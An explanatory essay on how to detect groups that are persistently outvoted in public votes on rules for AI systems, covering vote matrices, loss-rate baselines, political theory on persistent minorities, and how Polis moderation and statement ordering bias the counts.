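# Detecting persistently outvoted groups in public-input processes for AI norms

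## What it means to be persistently outvoted on rules for AI

Companies that build AI systems have to decide how those systems behave, such as whether a chatbot gives medical advice or takes sides in a political argument. Since 2023, some developers and researchers have put such questions to samples of the public. A public-input process is an organised exercise where members of the public vote on, or deliberate about, rules for AI behaviour. The organisers can easily report what share of people backed each rule, but it is harder to find out whether the people who lost on one rule also lost on most of the others.

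*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) gives the simplest case. If the same 51% of voters agree with each other in every round, majority rule gives them their way in 100% of the decisions, and the other 49% have no influence, except perhaps to break a tie.

In a process with 1,000 voters and 100 questions, every question could end 510 to 490 with the same 490 people losing each time. Each of them would then lose 100 times, and nobody else would ever lose. If the 490 losers were instead drawn at random for each question, the average person would lose 49 times, and almost certainly nobody would lose more than 70 times. The percentages for each question are identical in the two cases, so telling them apart requires a record of how each person voted.

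### The vote matrix and four kinds of losing

That record is the vote matrix, a table of votes with one row per participant and one column per statement. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the version used by Polis, open-source software for voting on short statements. In its matrix, agree is +1, disagree is −1, pass is 0, and a cell is empty if the participant never saw the statement.

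Here is an invented matrix, with seven people and six proposed rules for a chatbot:

1. Answer medical questions without reference to religious teaching.
2. Mention religious objections when describing a medical treatment.
3. Tell parents what their child has asked.
4. Leave religion out of health advice unless the user raises it.
5. Admit uncertainty openly.
6. Make jokes unless the user objects.

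| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Rule 6 | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 of 6 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | −1 | | +1 | −1 | 0 of 5 |
| Chloe | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | | 0 of 5 |
| Dev | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 of 5 |
| Eli | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 3 of 6 |
| Fay | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | 4 of 5 |
| Gus | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | | −1 | 4 of 5 |
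| **Majority** | adopted | rejected | rejected | adopted | adopted | rejected | |

A person loses a vote when the outcome goes against it, and their loss rate is the share of their votes that they lost (the table excludes passes). Dev lost one vote, as everyone eventually does. Eli lost half of his votes, but not as part of a group, since he voted with Fay and Gus on rule 3 and against them on the other rules. Fay and Gus each lost four votes out of five, and they voted the same way on all four rules that both of them answered. They form a losing bloc, which is a set of people who vote alike and have a high loss rate.

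It would be premature to call Fay and Gus a persistently outvoted group, meaning a bloc that keeps losing across distinct questions and over time. Rules 1, 2 and 4 are three wordings of one question, so the table covers only four distinct questions. On that count, Fay and Gus have each lost two of the three they answered, while Eli, who belongs to no bloc, has the worst record in the table, with three losses out of four.

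Identifying a persistently outvoted group requires a large number of distinct questions. The same people must also lose each time, which nobody can establish from a single session with participants who never return. Finally, they must lose more often than chance would produce. If 1,000 people voted by coin flip on five questions, about 31 would be expected to lose all five.

*How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"* (Su, 2019), a master's thesis in political theory, limits persistent minorities to people who have a fairly coherent outlook and disagree with the majority on most issues. It excludes people who vote on a whim, because nobody can predictably defeat an arbitrary choice. Su thinks radical feminists who reject the prevailing view of social and political institutions fit this description better than gun control campaigners, who may lose on that one policy and win on others.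 She also wants the disagreement to be deep, since a voter who only slightly preferred the other option can live with losing. A vote matrix is a poor guide to depth because it records the same −1 for someone mildly opposed to a rule and someone who finds it intolerable.

The more often individuals are outvoted, the more they resemble members of a bloc, because two people who both lost on a yes-or-no question must have voted the same way. Suppose two people voted on every question, and one lost on a fraction *a* of them and the other on a fraction *b*. If *a* + *b* is more than 1, they voted alike on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions. Two people who each lost 90% of the time therefore agreed on at least 80% of the questions, whether or not they think of themselves as a group. Two people who each lost 60% of the time are only guaranteed to have agreed on 20%, and may have very little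 in common. This guarantee doesn't hold when people see different statements, because two people could each have lost 90% of their votes without ever voting on the same statement.

### Why theorists treat it as more than ordinary defeat

Lani Guinier, a law professor who had litigated voting-rights cases for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, based her argument on reciprocity. In a talk titled *The Tyranny of the Majority*, like her 1994 book, she took from James Madison the idea that a majority behaves decently because it may be the minority next time. A majority that need not fear defections loses that incentive. Her example was Phillips County, Arkansas, where she said 56% of the electorate held all of the power, year after year. Black residents made up 53% of the county's population but 44% of its electorate, and voting followed race almost completely. Candidates needed more than half the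 votes to win, so a Black candidate could come first while white voters were split, then lose the run-off two weeks later. No Black candidate had won a county-wide election in the twentieth century.

In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, Guinier also examines a second defence of winner-takes-all voting, which is that the losers in one district may be the majority in another, so like-minded representatives elected there look after them. She replies that this fails if the same majority prevails in every district. The defence looks even weaker for AI rules if a developer trains one model on one set of rules for everybody, because there is then no other district where the losers could be the majority.

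In *The Constitution of Equality*, the political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues on grounds of equality that creating persistent minorities weakens a democracy's legitimate authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on democracy, which he co-wrote, gives the reasoning. People judge one another's interests badly and with bias, so each person has an interest in being able to correct other people's biases and in living in a world that makes sense to them. An equal say serves those interests and lets everyone see that society treats them as an equal. A group that never gets its way has the vote, but everyone can see that it gains neither benefit.

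This argument applies even when the majority means well. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes persistent minorities from majority tyranny because the majority may be trying to treat the minority well, but the two sides never agree on what good treatment is. For example, a majority could write ten chatbot rules intended to show respect for a religious minority, and members of that minority could vote against all ten.

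Not everyone accepts that persistently outvoted groups have a complaint. On the position Su calls pure proceduralism, political equality means an equal chance to influence the result. On this view, losing every time is unfortunate but not unfair, because everyone had one vote of equal weight. Others attribute the unfairness to unequal power. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that an adequate account of power must include "the power of numbers", the advantage of being among people disposed to vote as you do, and that democratic equality sometimes requires departing from strict majority rule.

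Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, doubt that unequal power explains what is wrong with being persistently outvoted. In their example, 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 Black voters vote repeatedly on white supremacy, always along racial lines. They agree that each Black voter intuitively has an objection. But no individual on either side could change the result by switching their vote, so in that sense all the voters are equally powerless.

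They then construct an electorate of five in which voter 1 usually stands alone against the other four. Occasionally voters 2 and 3 join her, and she wins three to two, so her vote is decisive. Voter 5 usually wins, but as one of four, so his vote is surplus. If voters 2 and 3 join her in more than 3 of every 23 votes but fewer than half, voter 1 loses more often than voter 5 but, holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, has more expected influence by a measure that Abizadeh himself proposed. A voter can therefore lose more often than another and still have more power, so a high loss rate is evidence only of unmet preferences.

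Christiano's argument about states should also be applied to chatbots with some caution. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano 2011) ties the case for equal votes to a "common world", where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with everyone else's, so that people have roughly equal stakes. But rules for an AI system may matter enormously to someone who depends on it at work and hardly at all to someone who never uses it. The seriousness of an outvoted group's complaint will depend on how much its members rely on the system and whether they can switch to another.

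### Groups that lose because of what they want

A group may lose constantly because its demands would wrong other people. If the numbers in Ingham and Kolodny's case were swapped, the million people who lose every vote would be the supporters of white supremacy. Their loss rate would be the same as that of the Black voters in the original, but few people would want the voting rule changed to let the white supremacists win sometimes.

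The objection is correct as an argument against automatic remedies. Finding a persistently outvoted group shows that the same people keep losing, but not whether they should have won. Su similarly would postpone judgment on a group's demands until the group has had the chance to present its case, which is only possible once somebody has noticed the group. The objection does mean that an organiser who reports a losing bloc should also report which rules it lost on, or readers will take the number alone for a grievance.

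Theorists have tried to specify in advance which outvoted groups count as persistent minorities. Abizadeh, as Ingham and Kolodny report, defines persistent minorities by their members' place in a social structure such as language, ethnicity, race, class or geography. On his view, democratic equality does not require special voting arrangements for libertarians or Bolsheviks who are always outnumbered. Ingham and Kolodny reply that his theory of power cannot exclude these groups, since a million voters who follow the Bolshevik party line can be outnumbered just as reliably as a racial minority.

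### Groups defined by demography and groups defined by votes

That dispute matters in practice because an analyst has to decide whom to look for. One approach defines the groups beforehand, by traits such as age, religion or language, and compares how often they lose. The other looks for people who voted alike, whoever they are. Chandak and colleagues take the second approach, and their fairness guarantees cover any set of voters who support a common option in some of the rounds. *The Millian Thoughts of Lani Guinier* similarly reads Guinier as protecting people with minority viewpoints regardless of race.

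In Phillips County the choice would hardly have mattered, because race predicted the vote so well, but elsewhere it can matter a lot. If a losing bloc of 60 people among 1,000 participants is spread evenly over every age band, region and religion, it makes up about 6% of each category. No category's average stands out, so a breakdown by demography misses the bloc.

An example of the opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Suppose fifty deaf participants vote with the majority on 45 of 50 rules and lose together on the five that concern access to voice-based systems. Their loss rate is 10%, so they are not persistently outvoted under the definition above, even though they lost every vote on the rules that affected them most. Any method that groups people by overall similarity will group them with the majority, so the demographic label is needed to find the pattern.

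### What the three kinds of process ask of people

Polis opens with a prompt and usually some starter statements from the organisers. Participants see one statement at a time, in a semi-random order, and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on. The resulting vote matrix generally has many gaps, because participants may propose far more statements than anyone has time to read. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, treats this problem as inherent in large online deliberations. Small and colleagues note that people can take part anonymously through a social media login, or through an organiser's own website that links their votes to outside information about them. Without such a link, an analyst has no demographic data to go with the votes.

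A **collective constitution** is a written set of principles for training an AI model, based on public votes. Participants vote on candidate principles, on Polis or a similar platform, and may propose more. The organisers then apply a selection rule, edit the selected principles into a single document and train a model on it. This process produces a vote matrix and a record of which principles were included or left out, so an analyst can count losses by comparing votes with actual outcomes.

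**A deliberative poll** asks a random sample of people to fill in a questionnaire, read briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups and then answer the same questions again. Because everyone gets the same questions, the data have far fewer gaps. Each person also gives two sets of answers, often along with demographic details. However, the organisers may not adopt a rule at the end. In that case nobody has strictly lost, and an analyst has to treat the majority's answer to each question as though it had been the outcome.

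## Counting losses and comparing them with chance

The first step in finding out whether the same people keep losing is to calculate each participant's loss rate, which is the number of votes they lost divided by the number they cast. This leaves out passes, which can change the rate a lot. Someone who votes on 10 of 30 statements, passes on the rest and loses 8 times has a loss rate of 80%, but including passes in the denominator would lower it to 27%. Leaving them out makes sense if people pass because they don't care, but less sense if they pass because they dislike both answers. The vote matrix records a 0 in both cases, so it doesn't show why someone passed.

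An analyst can calculate a group's loss rate in several ways. Suppose one member casts 100 votes and loses 20, while another casts 10 and loses 9. The average of their two loss rates is 55%, but their pooled loss rate is 26%, or 29 losses out of 110 votes. Pooling gives more weight to people who vote a lot, so the average is usually better for measuring how individuals fare. An analyst can also count a loss whenever the position that most of the group took was defeated, but this ignores members who disagreed with their own group.

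"Losing" also needs a definition. If a ballot measure fails, the existing, known law stays in place, but if a rule is left out of a collective constitution, the model's behaviour on that point depends on the rest of its training. Someone who voted against "Tell parents what their child has asked" counts as a winner when the organisers leave the rule out, but the chatbot might tell the parents anyway. It therefore helps to count rules adopted over a person's objection separately from rules the person wanted that were left out. In the invented matrix above, Fay had two losses of each kind.

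### Weighting questions by importance

The plain loss rate treats every question as equally important. *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting*, by Gafni and Golan (2024), explicitly restricts its model to decisions that have two options and equal weight, with a person getting 1 for each win and 0 for each loss.

A weighted loss rate is the total weight of the votes a person lost divided by the total weight of all the votes they cast. The fifty deaf participants from earlier had a plain loss rate of 10%, or five rules out of 50. If each of those five rules has ten times the weight of each of the other 45, the participants' weighted loss rate is 50 out of 95, or 53%.

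It is hard to decide who should set the weights. Participants who set their own have a reason to exaggerate the importance of whatever they expect to lose, and an analyst who sets them can produce or remove a losing group by choosing the numbers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the unweighted figure next to a weighted one, with weights from a separate survey that asked people what mattered to them before anyone counted the votes.

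### What loss counts showed in American elections

Political scientists have already counted losses in this way for elections. In *Who Loses in American Democracy?*, Hajnal (2009) used the whole series of Voter News Service exit polls and a sample of mayoral elections to count how many voters in each demographic group had backed a losing candidate. African Americans were consistently more likely than other groups to lose, except in elections to the House of Representatives.

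Good Authority's *African American Voters as Superlosers* (2009) reports that 41% of African Americans were "superlosers", people who voted for losing candidates for president, Congress and governor within a given year. The share was 14% among Asian Americans, 9% among whites and 4% among Latinos. It was 24% among Democrats and 21% among liberals. Many African Americans belonged to both of those groups, but wide gaps remained after Hajnal adjusted for party, ideology and other traits.

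These percentages are hard to convert into loss rates for individual contests. If the three contests were unrelated, a group would have to lose each of them about 74% of the time for 41% of its members to lose all three. But many people vote for the same party all the way down the ballot. If the same people always lost all three contests, the loss rate for each contest would be only 41%. Good Authority also points out that votes for candidates don't show which policies people wanted.

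Ballot propositions are closer to votes on AI rules because people vote directly on policies. *Minorities and Direct Legislation* (Hajnal, Gerber and Louch, 2002) used 17 *Los Angeles Times* exit polls from 1978 to 2000, which covered 51 California propositions and 195,019 reported votes. Black, Latino and Asian American voters each lost 44% of the time and white voters lost 39% of the time, a much smaller gap than in the superloser figures.

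The paper then narrowed the set of propositions and adjusted for income, education, party, ideology and other traits. The table converts the paper's estimated chances of winning a vote into chances of losing one.

| Propositions counted | White | Black | Latino | Asian American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38% | 40% | 41% | 40% |
| On issues minority voters ranked most important | 41% | 41% | 48% | 41% |
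| On which over 60% of Latinos voted the same way | 37% | 37% | 40% | 39% |
| Directly targeting racial or ethnic minorities | 30% | 36% | 61% | 44% |

The gap between Latino and white voters is 3 points across all propositions, 7 points on the important issues (education, crime, the economy, immigration and poverty) and 31 points on the targeted measures. Hajnal and colleagues found only eight targeted measures among 128 initiatives and referendums since 1970, so these have almost no effect on an unweighted average. One of them was Proposition 187, which denied most public services to illegal immigrants. Sixty-three percent of white voters and 23% of Latino voters supported it. The courts later overturned it, so its opponents eventually got the result they wanted, but the vote is still recorded as a loss for them in a loss count.

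Liberals, a group defined by its opinions, lost 70% of the time on the measures that targeted Latinos, even more often than Latinos did.

The authors conclude that there was little overall bias against minorities, partly because minority voters won more often than they lost. This is weak evidence, because more than half of the votes on any question decided by majority are on the winning side, so voters as a whole must win more often than they lose. Comparing minority voters' loss rate with everyone else's is fairer, and it shows a small but real disadvantage. *Who loses in direct democracy?* (2012) also finds that California's minority voters were 2 to 5 percentage points less likely to win than otherwise similar white voters. That gap remained after the study excluded racially targeted propositions, because minority voters also lost more often on subjects such as housing, health, taxes and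 transportation.

The white majority was rarely united, so it didn't dominate. On the average proposition, only 61% of white voters voted the same way, and white and non-white voters agreed with each other more often than not.

These results don't show whether the same individuals kept losing, because the average respondent in the 2002 study reported fewer than three votes and each exit poll used a new sample. A group loss rate of 44% could mean that every member loses 44% of the time, or that 44% of them lose every time and the rest never do. Losses can also depend on who is in power. For his later book *Dangerously Divided*, Hajnal compared federal spending with the preferences of about half a million Americans over four decades. Clark reports in *A Nation Dangerously Divided* that Hajnal found the government was 5% more likely to ignore Black voters' preferences than white voters', but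 that the gap disappeared when Democrats held both the presidency and Congress.

### How many people would lose this often by luck

A vote matrix can be used to count each person's losses, but some people will lose often by chance, so the count needs a baseline. Suppose 1,002 people each vote on 34 statements and have a 25% chance of being on the losing side on each one, independently of their other votes. The number of losses per person then follows a binomial distribution with an average of 8.5. The chance that a person loses more than half the time, meaning 18 or more losses, is about 0.00044, so the expected number of such people among the 1,002 is about 0.4.

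Under those assumptions, about a third of such exercises would have at least one person who lost more than half of their votes, so finding one is no cause for alarm. Only about one exercise in a hundred would have three or more. If the organisers found 40 such people, chance could not explain it.

Real statements do not all have the same margin. Suppose that 17 of the 34 statements have 5% of voters on the losing side and the other 17 have 45%. The average is still 25%, but the expected number of people losing more than half falls to about 0.04, a tenth of what it was. To lose that often, a person would typically have to lose most of the close votes and several of the lopsided ones. An analyst who plugs the average into the binomial formula will therefore overestimate how many people lose this often by chance, and may overlook a real excess.

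The error goes the other way when people see different statements. If half of the participants see only close statements, where 45% of voters lose, and the other half see only lopsided ones, where 5% lose, the average is still 25%. But more than 100 people in the first half would lose over half of their votes by luck, and they would look like a losing group only because of what the software showed them.

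Giving each person their own baseline fixes this. A person's expected loss rate is the share of voters who lost on each statement that person voted on, averaged across those statements. The excess is the person's actual loss rate minus the expected rate. Someone who lost 18 of 34 votes (53%) with an expected rate of 45% has an excess of 8 points, which is about one standard deviation and not unusual. If the expected rate were 25%, the same 18 losses would give an excess of 28 points, or nearly four standard deviations.

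To test the whole matrix at once, an analyst can shuffle it:

1. For each statement, keep the same numbers of agree and disagree votes, and the same set of people who voted.
2. Deal those votes out at random among those people, separately for each statement.
3. Keep the outcomes as they were, and count how many people now lose more than half of their votes.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and see how often the shuffled matrices produce as many heavy losers as the real one.

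Shuffling handles unequal margins and missing votes automatically. However, it also destroys every link between a person's votes on different statements, so a positive result only establishes that such links exist. People's opinions are nearly always correlated to some extent, so a large enough vote matrix will almost certainly give a positive result.

### When thirty statements are one question

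One reason votes may be correlated is that statements repeat the same question. If all 34 statements were rewordings of a single question on which 25% of people were in the minority, about 250 of the 1,002 participants would lose all 34 times because of one disagreement.

The usual way to measure this overlap starts from the correlation matrix, a table giving the correlation between the votes on every pair of statements, from −1 to 1. Its eigenvalues, written λ, measure how much of the variation in votes lies along each of several independent directions. The effective number of questions is

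(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If *n* statements are all unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the formula gives *n*. If they are all perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is *n*, the others are 0, and the formula gives 1.

The effective number of independent statements can be calculated without finding the eigenvalues, because the eigenvalues always add up to *n* and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations in the table. The effective number is therefore *n*² divided by that sum. For example, if there are 30 statements and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the table contains 30 ones on its diagonal and 870 other entries, each of which is 0.25 when squared. The squares add up to 247.5, and 900 divided by 247.5 is about 3.6, so the 30 statements are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones. Adding more statements with the same correlation doesn't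 help much, since 100 of them are equivalent to about 3.9 and no number of them can be equivalent to more than 4.

This greatly raises the chance baseline. As a rough guide, if the 34 statements amounted to four independent questions, each with a 25% chance of losing, a participant would have about a 5% chance of losing at least three. Around 51 of the 1,002 participants would then lose more than half by luck, compared with 0.4 if all 34 votes were independent.

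The formula has two weaknesses. First, small samples distort it, because unrelated statements show small correlations by chance and the formula squares and adds them all. With 100 participants, it would give a count of about 23 for 30 completely unrelated statements.

The other, more serious weakness is that the formula cannot distinguish votes that are correlated because the statements repeat each other from votes that are correlated because the same people oppose each other on many different subjects. If the same 490 people lose 510 to 490 on 100 questions, every correlation is 1 or −1, so the effective number of questions is 1, even if the questions range from medical advice to copyright. An analyst who concluded that these people had lost only once would dismiss the clearest possible example of a persistently outvoted group.

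Somebody therefore has to read the statements. Ideally, people who haven't seen the votes would sort them by subject and merge those that amount to the same question. If votes on the remaining questions are still correlated, that is evidence of a lasting division between people. The effective number still helps us judge how surprising a high loss rate is, but we can't use it to tell whether two questions are distinct.

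### Heavy losers who are not a bloc

Even a large number of people with high loss rates may have little in common. The standard illustration is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Five people vote yes or no on three issues:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
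| Voter 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Voter 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Voter 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| **Result** | passes 3–2 | passes 3–2 | passes 3–2 | |

Every issue passes by majority vote, but a majority of the voters lose on most of the issues. The three losers are not a bloc, since any two of them agree on only one issue. Voters 1 and 2, for example, agree only on issue 3, and voter 1 agrees just as often with voter 4, who is not one of the losers. An analyst could correctly report that 60% of participants lose two thirds of the time, but would be wrong to look for something that unites them.

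The paradox can occur only when votes are fairly close on average. If everyone votes on everything, the average loss rate across people equals the average share of voters on the losing side. If more than half of the people lost more than half of their votes, that average would exceed 25%. So in a process where an average of 25% of voters lose on each statement, most participants cannot lose more than half of their votes. In the example above, 40% of voters lose on each issue.

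Losses can be more extreme when voters may approve both options. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, prove that one person can then lose every round even though no two voters clash more than once. Suppose there are 101 voters and 50 rounds. In every round, Helen accepts only option X, two other people accept only option Y, and the remaining 98 accept either. Option Y wins by 100 approvals to 99. The pair that accepts only Y changes each round, so that each of the other 100 voters is in it once. Helen loses all 50 rounds, although no stable majority opposes her. Nobody else ever loses, so the highest possible loss rate here belongs to one person and not to a group.

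Loss rates can identify the people worth examining. Showing whether those people form a group also requires comparing their votes to see how often they agree with each other.

### Runs of losses over time

The loss rate doesn't show when the losses happened. Two people might each lose 25 votes out of 50, but one wins every other time while the other loses the first 25 in a row and may well have given up by then. Researchers who study perpetual voting, where the same electorate makes a series of decisions, measure losing streaks with the longest dry spell, the largest number of consecutive decisions that went against a person.

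Long losing streaks also happen by chance. If 1,002 people each cast 34 independent votes with a 25% chance of losing each one, about 22 of them would lose five in a row at some point. Streaks are also informative only if the order of the votes matters. When software shows statements in a semi-random order during one sitting, whether someone's losses fall in a row depends on the order the software happened to use. A losing streak becomes informative if a developer consults the same people every few months and changes its rules each time.

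An analyst can also compare a person's losses with how much support their views have. Gafni and Golan use the "random dictator share", which is the number of decisions a person would expect to win if one participant, picked at random, decided everything. If the same 51 people outvote the same 49 on 100 decisions, each of the 49 has a random dictator share of 49 but wins nothing. Theories of proportional representation address whether they are entitled to those 49 wins. Some shortfalls are unavoidable. If four people each hold a different combination of views on two yes-or-no questions, each has a random dictator share of 1, but whatever the group decides, one of them loses both times.

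In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated how group size and absence affect dry spells. In their standard set-up, 14 majority voters and 6 minority voters chose among five options in each of 50 rounds, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. They tested ordinary approval voting, where the option with the most approvals wins, and three rules that favour people who won less in past rounds.

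Under the three history-based rules, smaller minorities generally waited longer between wins. This barely affected a separate measure of how unequally influence was spread, because a small minority is due few wins. A small group can therefore receive roughly its proportional share and still wait a very long time between wins, so organisers who publish only a measure of overall inequality could miss these waits.

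Absence also lengthened dry spells under the history-based rules, increasingly so as more people stayed away. Part of the problem is that if absence counts as approving nothing, a person who stayed at home is recorded as losing that round, even if they would have liked the outcome. Ordinary approval voting sometimes became fairer when people were absent. Shah and colleagues suggest that this happened when many majority voters were away at once and the minority could win.

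Another test replaced each absent voter with a model trained on that person's earlier votes. Dry spells and inequality stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half of the rounds. But the test favoured this method, because the simulated voters chose by weighing the features of each option, which is how the replacement models assumed people choose.

The simulations also assumed that majority and minority voters were equally likely to be absent. But people who keep losing may be more likely to stop taking part, which would badly distort a loss count. If a losing bloc makes up 60 of 1,000 participants and half of its members quit after the second round, its share of the remaining participants falls from 6% to about 3%. The organisers could easily mistake this drop for progress.

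## Which statements people vote on, and what fills the gaps

A loss count covers only the proposed rules people voted on. Before a rule gets any votes on Polis, somebody has to write it, a moderator may have to approve it, and the software has to show it to people. If a rule on which a minority would have been outvoted fails at any of these steps, the loss rates for that minority's members come out too low, and the finished vote matrix doesn't show the omission.

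Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied these steps in 119 Polis consultations with about 6.5 million votes in total. He searched the web for public mentions of Polis, downloaded the data that organisers had published, and kept the consultations that had at least 100 voters and a clear start and finish. The sample therefore excludes consultations whose organisers kept their data private. The study is a single-author preprint from August 2026. It is observational, so consultations that differ in their moderation may also differ in topic or audience. The public files rarely record when a moderator acted or what each participant saw, so Gelauff inferred both from the votes.

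### Who writes the statements

The median consultation in Gelauff's sample opened with 23 starter statements from the organisers, known as seeds.

Participants can raise questions that the organisers missed, but their statements tend to attract less disagreement. Gelauff found that 29.4% of votes on organisers' seed statements were disagreements, compared with 17.0% of votes on participants' statements. He couldn't tell whether participants write more agreeable statements or Polis shows agreeable ones more often. Either way, organisers who rely on participants for most statements may record fewer losses than those who write contentious seed statements.

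*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which 1,002 American adults voted on rules for a chatbot from the AI developer Anthropic. The team wrote 21 seed statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's existing principles, and labelled eight as potentially controversial. One put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Whatever the outcome on these two, people with firm views on at least one side had to lose something.

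The team thought the seeds probably hadn't changed the result much, because participants eventually had 275 statements to vote on. But seeds also influence what people write. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed out-of-scope statements.

### The vote that authors never cast

When someone submits a statement, Polis automatically records that they agree with it and never lets them vote on it. To check this assumption, Gelauff predicted each submitter's vote from their earlier votes on other statements and from how other people's votes on those statements correlated with votes on the new one. He had enough data to do this for 6,980 of 14,105 statements. For 18.5% of those, he predicted that the submitter would disagree.

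The predictions are too rough to show that 18.5% of authors opposed their own statements. But some people may submit a view they dislike to see others reject it, and Polis would then count the rejection as a loss for them, even though they wanted it.

One wrong vote out of 34 hardly changes a person's loss rate, but many people cast far fewer votes. According to *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025), up to a third of the voters in a Polis consultation often respond to only one statement, and that is often their own. Someone whose only vote is on their own statement has a loss rate of either 0% or 100%, based on a vote that was recorded automatically. An analyst should remove these automatic votes before counting losses.

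### What moderators remove

Under strict moderation, other participants can't see a new statement until the organiser approves it, while under permissive moderation they can see it until the organiser removes it. Just over half of the consultations whose setting Gelauff could establish used strict moderation. Participants never find out whether the organiser accepted their statement.

Organisers rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted in Gelauff's sample, although the largest consultations dominate that figure and the typical organiser rejected a smaller share. Huang and colleagues received 1,127 statements and kept 275 after moderation. They removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, but rewrote statements where they could.

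Removing duplicates makes a loss count more reliable, but moderators have to decide what counts as a duplicate. Suppose one participant writes "The AI should respect all religions" and another writes "The AI should not contradict religious teaching". A busy moderator might keep only the first. Nearly everyone would agree with it, and nobody would vote on the second, where a religious minority would have lost.

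Moderators can also remove a disagreement from the vote for practical reasons. Huang and colleagues rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. People may disagree sharply about whether a chatbot should report its users, but rejecting the statement meant that neither side could be outvoted on it.

Some evidence suggests that moderators don't generally target divisive statements. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that already had at least ten votes with other statements from the same consultations that had the same number of votes. Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower for the rejected statements, mostly because more people passed on them. The difference in disagreement was small enough to be due to chance. This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison excludes statements that organisers rejected before people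 had voted on them.

Organisers can't edit a statement either. To fix its wording, they must reject it and submit a replacement, which starts with no votes. Polis ignores votes on rejected statements when it sorts participants into opinion groups, but keeps them in the exported data. Gelauff counted about 181,000 of these votes, 89% of which people had actually cast. An analyst who wants to know what a minority lost should look at these votes too.

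### How the software chooses the next statement

An approved statement still has to reach people, and Polis's semi-random order normally gives some statements a much better chance than others. The weight, which Gelauff took from the source code and Small and colleagues also describe, is

priority = [agree rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + extremity) × newness]²

The agree rate is the number of agrees plus 1, divided by the number of votes plus 2, and the pass rate works the same way. These additions start both rates at one half for every statement and stop its priority from reaching zero. Extremity measures how far a statement lies from the centre of Polis's two-dimensional map of opinion, and is higher for statements that separate people. Newness starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen.

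For statements with the same extremity and no passes, the table gives each one's priority as a multiple of the priority of a statement that everyone rejected.

| Share agreeing | After 10 votes | After 30 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 121 | 961 |
| 80% | 81 | 625 |
| 50% | 36 | 256 |
| 20% | 9 | 49 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

If the first ten voters on one statement all agree and the first ten on another all disagree, someone who has answered neither is 121 times as likely to see the popular statement next as the unpopular one.

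As a result, loss counts from Polis will tend to capture rules adopted over a minority's objections better than rules the minority wanted and didn't get. If 80% of people support a rule and a bloc opposes it, Polis shows the rule widely and records plenty of the bloc's votes against it. But if only the bloc supports a rule and 20% of voters agree with it, then after 30 votes it has about a thirteenth of the first rule's priority. Most members of the bloc may never see the rule they wanted, so their loss rates won't include its defeat.

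Extremity works in the other direction, because a statement that divides people gets a higher score. But the (1 + extremity) term would have to be about 3.6 times as large to cancel a thirteenfold disadvantage.

Passes lower a statement's priority even more than disagrees do. After the author's automatic agree, three disagrees leave a statement with about 1/6 of the priority it would have had with three agrees, and three passes leave it with about 1/39. A rule about sign language might get three passes because the first three people to see it know nothing about the subject.

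These weights did not always apply. Gelauff found that every statement had the same priority until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. An analyst therefore needs to know when a consultation ran before deciding whether its missing votes are random. Huang and colleagues ran theirs in 2023, when the standard software applied the weights, but they used a modified version of Polis.

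Even when statements have equal priority, they don't all get the same number of votes. Small and colleagues point out that early statements have longer to collect votes, and that people who arrive early miss later statements unless they come back. If organisers recruit a minority in the second week, many of the majority will never see the minority's statements, although the minority can vote on everything the majority proposed in the first week.

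### How few answers two people share

Adding statements to a consultation does little to make people vote more. Gelauff divided most of his sample into consultations where participants tended to finish the list, with a median of 85 statements, and open-ended ones, with a median of 208. On a first visit, the median participant cast 33 votes in the shorter consultations, or 93% of the available statements, and 27 votes in the open-ended ones, or 15%. The percentages are estimates because he had to work out which statements were available when each person took part.

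A short list therefore produces a nearly complete vote matrix but may omit a minority's question. If organisers lengthen the list, it is more likely to include that question, but most people won't answer it.

In Huang and colleagues' exercise, people voted on an average of 34 of the 275 statements. If each person had voted on 34 statements chosen at random, any two people would have had about four in common (34 × 34 ÷ 275). That is too few to tell whether two people think alike. If 25% of voters are on the losing side of each statement and people vote independently, two people who voted on the same four statements have a 15% chance of agreeing on all four.

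Checking whether the same people lost on two particular rules would be just as hard, because only about 15 of the 1,002 participants would have voted on both. In a losing bloc of 60 people, on average fewer than one would have voted on both.

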